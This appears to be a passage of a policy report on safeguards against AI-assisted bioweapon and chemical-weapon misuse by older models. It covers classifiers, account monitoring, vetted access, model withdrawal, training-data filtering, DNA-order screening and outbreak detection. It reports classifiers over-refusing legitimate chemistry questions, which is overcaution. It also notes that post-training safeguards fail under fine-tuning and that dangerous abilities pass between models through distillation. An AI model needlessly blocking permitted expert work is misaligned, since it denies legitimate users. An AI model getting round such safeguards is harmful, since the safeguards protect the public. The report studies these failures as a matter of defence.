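The average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a classifier blocks legitimate users with specialist questions, such as chemists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set but 26% of those in a much harder one. The 0.05% figure for the second version covers all kinds of traffic. If one request in a thousand were an advanced chemistry question, and the classifier blocked a quarter of those and nothing else, the overall rate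 would be only 0.025%. The paper also reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink.

### New classifiers for old models

A classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can improve the classifier after the model is released. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, and says that starting with a very broad biology classifier let it offer the model while it worked on a more precise one. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules with experts' advice and retraining the classifier. The new version still blocks some low-risk questions as a safety margin.

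A developer can also put a new classifier in front of an old model. Anthropic's newer system is evidently not limited to its newest models, since the company's estimate of 1% extra computing was for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The probe would have to be adapted to each model because it uses that model's internal activations.

But an estimate of the cost does not commit Anthropic to protecting every older model. Anthropic mostly matches its safeguards to what it thinks a model can do. *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes how biology requests that Fable 5.1 declines go to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology. Alexandra Sanderford gave a similar reason for letting Claude send users to a previous version.

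Leaving a hosted older model without a classifier is reasonable if the developer has judged the model's abilities correctly, but Brent and McKelvey dispute those judgments for the models of 2024. A classifier now adds about 1% to the computing needed, so cost is no longer a good reason to omit one. Avoiding needless refusals is a better reason, particularly if the model is too weak to help an attacker.

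None of this reaches the copies of Llama 3.1 that people run privately.

### Watching accounts and vetting scientists

Account monitoring looks for misuse that is visible only across many conversations, and human reviewers can then decide whether to ban the user or tell the authorities. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes Anthropic cutting off users because of a pattern of behaviour, even though some of their requests had gone through.

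The public evidence for monitoring consists of cases like these, which show that it catches some people but can't show how many it misses. False alarms matter too, because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose one user in a million is dangerous and monitoring wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. Among 100 million users, it would flag at most 100 dangerous people and about 10,000 innocent ones. A large company could review that many accounts, but its staff would be reading the private conversations of thousands of innocent people.

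Monitoring works on any model the developer hosts, however old. But a pattern of misuse often becomes clear late, when the user may already have some of the answers.

Verified access is for scientists whose legitimate work the safeguards block. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Through the programme, OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. Under a separate scheme, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations provide information about themselves and their planned work to use OpenAI's general-purpose models for biology.

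The most capable biology models may be available only to vetted users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a specialised model, which eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use since September. OpenAI's conditions at the April launch included legitimate research, work on improving human health, and strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic has an invitation-only programme for vetted researchers.

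These schemes probably suit universities and drug companies much better than independent researchers or small laboratories, which may find it hard to document their security controls. It is also unclear how well the vetting works, since the developers' descriptions cover what they ask applicants but not how accurate their decisions are.

Anthropic's planning trials suggested that models give more help to people who already know more, and verified access gives exactly those people fewer restrictions. Checking an applicant's employer and laboratory is useful, but Anthropic has banned working scientists whose intentions it could not determine. Vetting therefore works better if the developer keeps monitoring people after granting them access.

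### Taking a model out of service

Withdrawal is the simplest safeguard. Nobody needs to test how many dangerous questions get through, because on the developer's own service none do.

Withdrawing a model does not delete answers that users have already saved. It is also incomplete while other companies still run the model, as they may after Anthropic retires a Claude model from its own service.

Withdrawing a model also moves its users to a newer one, which is usually more capable in biology and chemistry. The public is probably safer if the newer model has a strong classifier, but withdrawal might increase the risk if the classifier is weak, because the older model's gaps in knowledge and mistakes provided some of the protection.

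When a developer retires a model, businesses have to rebuild software that depended on it, and researchers can no longer repeat their experiments. Losing access also makes it harder to test whether 2024 models could guide a novice. An outside team that wanted to run a laboratory trial with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would now need Anthropic's help. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the weights and giving approved researchers supervised access, without putting the model back on sale.

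### Removing dangerous material before training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Developers can filter the training data, removing dangerous material before pre-training so that the model has much less to reveal.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on biology. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and compared those trained on text that had passed through a multi-stage filter with one trained on the unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about the removed topics, which served as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

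They also checked whether the protection would last, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model. The filtered models substantially resisted further training on as many as 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training had failed more than ten times sooner.

This is the most encouraging result for future open-weight models, because the protection is part of the weights, so every copy of the model has it. But a larger model might infer more from the text left after filtering, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as the models in the study. Filtering also affects only what a model has learned, so the researchers recommend combining it with other safeguards.

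In Anthropic's research on distillation, dangerous biological abilities passed between models through conversations that contained little biology. This is another reason to doubt filtering, since removing only the obviously dangerous text may remove less ability than it seems to. Developers need to measure filtering's effect on large models directly.

Filtering training data may also remove material that a vaccine researcher needs, and verifying the researcher's identity won't put it back into the model. A developer could train a second version on the full text for vetted users, but this would be expensive. Developers and scientists would also have to agree on what to remove. According to Axios, an international group of over 100 researchers wants stricter limits on the use of sensitive biological data in training.

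Filtering training data cannot change models that are already public. Meta finished training Llama 3.1 in 2024, and the copies people downloaded then still contain whatever the model learned. A developer could train a safer replacement on filtered data, but people could keep the original.

The next open-weight models are still worth protecting, because they will contain more knowledge. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates open models are four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If the gap in biology is similar, an ability that developers now guard with classifiers could appear within a year in an open model without them. AISI called the growing hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk in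 biology may be larger or smaller, but releasing a model would be just as irreversible.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some safeguards work no matter where an attacker got the instructions. One is screening orders for custom-made DNA and RNA, which laboratories routinely buy from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens compares each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and looks more closely at anything suspicious.

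Suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure that also covers keeping records and reporting problematic orders to the authorities. They updated it in 2017.

The US government published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An executive order then made screening a condition of federal funding, through a framework that the government issued in 2024. A May 2025 executive order required federal agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness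 office.

The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes its requirements. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the laboratory machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

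NIST will also test the suppliers and the software by trying to defeat them. Earlier policy relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, so this should produce much better evidence on how well screening works. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

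Congress is considering whether to require screening by law. The Senate has S. 3741, and the House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two into one law that covers all suppliers. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in June, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation for the whole US market. Companies that already pay for screening have a reason to support it, because they have to compete with any that don't.

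The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA and RNA in the country. It is voluntary, as a minister confirmed in a parliamentary answer in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). The Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 regulates a list of pathogens and toxins, and users must comply with it when they handle related synthetic material. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and RAND Europe have also surveyed users about screening policy.

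The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would introduce common EU rules against the misuse of biotechnology, including duties to screen and report, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The Act was still a proposal in late June 2026, when the law firm Arthur Cox published *Bridging the Gap*.

In the next few years, American rules may matter more abroad than any treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if suppliers must screen to sell in the United States, many foreign companies will do the same to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for companies that export, though it depends on Congress or the White House keeping the requirement.

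Screening orders for genetic material means identity checks, some paperwork and occasional delays for legitimate customers. This is a modest inconvenience compared with a chatbot that won't discuss virology, and it mainly affects people who place orders rather than everyone who asks about genetic material.

### Controls on chemicals

DNA screening does not protect against most chemical weapons. The equivalent safeguard for those is control over the chemicals themselves. The United States, the United Kingdom and every EU country belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules, with the tightest limits on those that have few peaceful uses, and requires each member to write its prohibitions into national law. The United States did so through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and the United Kingdom through the Chemical Weapons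 Act 1996. EU countries have their own laws, and the EU's Dual-Use Regulation adds common export controls.

Governments require licenses for some activities, and suppliers can question an order that doesn't fit a customer's business. Most of the paperwork and inspections fall on chemical companies.

No experiment shows how many attacks these controls have prevented, and it is hard to imagine one that could. The best evidence is the judgement of specialists such as those Bajema and Zarka surveyed, who still think it is difficult to get large quantities of the necessary chemicals.

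### Catching an outbreak early

Public-health detection can limit an outbreak after every other safeguard has failed. Doctors report unusual illnesses, laboratories identify the cause, and some health agencies test wastewater for pathogens. The sooner they notice an outbreak, the fewer people have been infected when the response begins. For example, if cases double every four days, noticing the outbreak 12 days earlier means responding when there are one-eighth as many cases.

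AI could also help detect threats sooner and develop countermeasures faster, as OpenAI proposes in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. As part of this plan, OpenAI is paying for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind for early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. The plan is too new to have produced much evidence, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting its models as part of the solution. But the case for faster detection doesn't depend on AI, because faster detection would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

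Early detection helps most against contagious diseases, because it can prevent later infections. In a chemical attack, most of the harm may happen within minutes or hours, so quick identification mainly helps doctors choose the right treatment.

### Which safeguards reach which older models

The three models that Brent and McKelvey tested show how much the options depend on the way a developer released a model.

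| Safeguard | Still offered (GPT-4o in the API) | Withdrawn (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Open-weight (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The developer can add or improve one | Needed only where the model still runs or if it returns | Only on copies whose operators choose to run one |
| Account monitoring and verified access | The developer can introduce both | Needed only where the model still runs or if it returns | Only on services that host the model |
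| Withdrawal | Possible at any time | Already done on the developer's own service | Impossible for downloaded copies |
| Filtering of training data | Too late for this model | Too late for this model | Too late for this model, but can protect future releases |
| DNA-order screening and chemical controls | Work regardless of the model | Work regardless of the model, including for saved answers | Work regardless of the model |
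| Public-health detection | Works regardless of the model | Works regardless of the model | Works regardless of the model |
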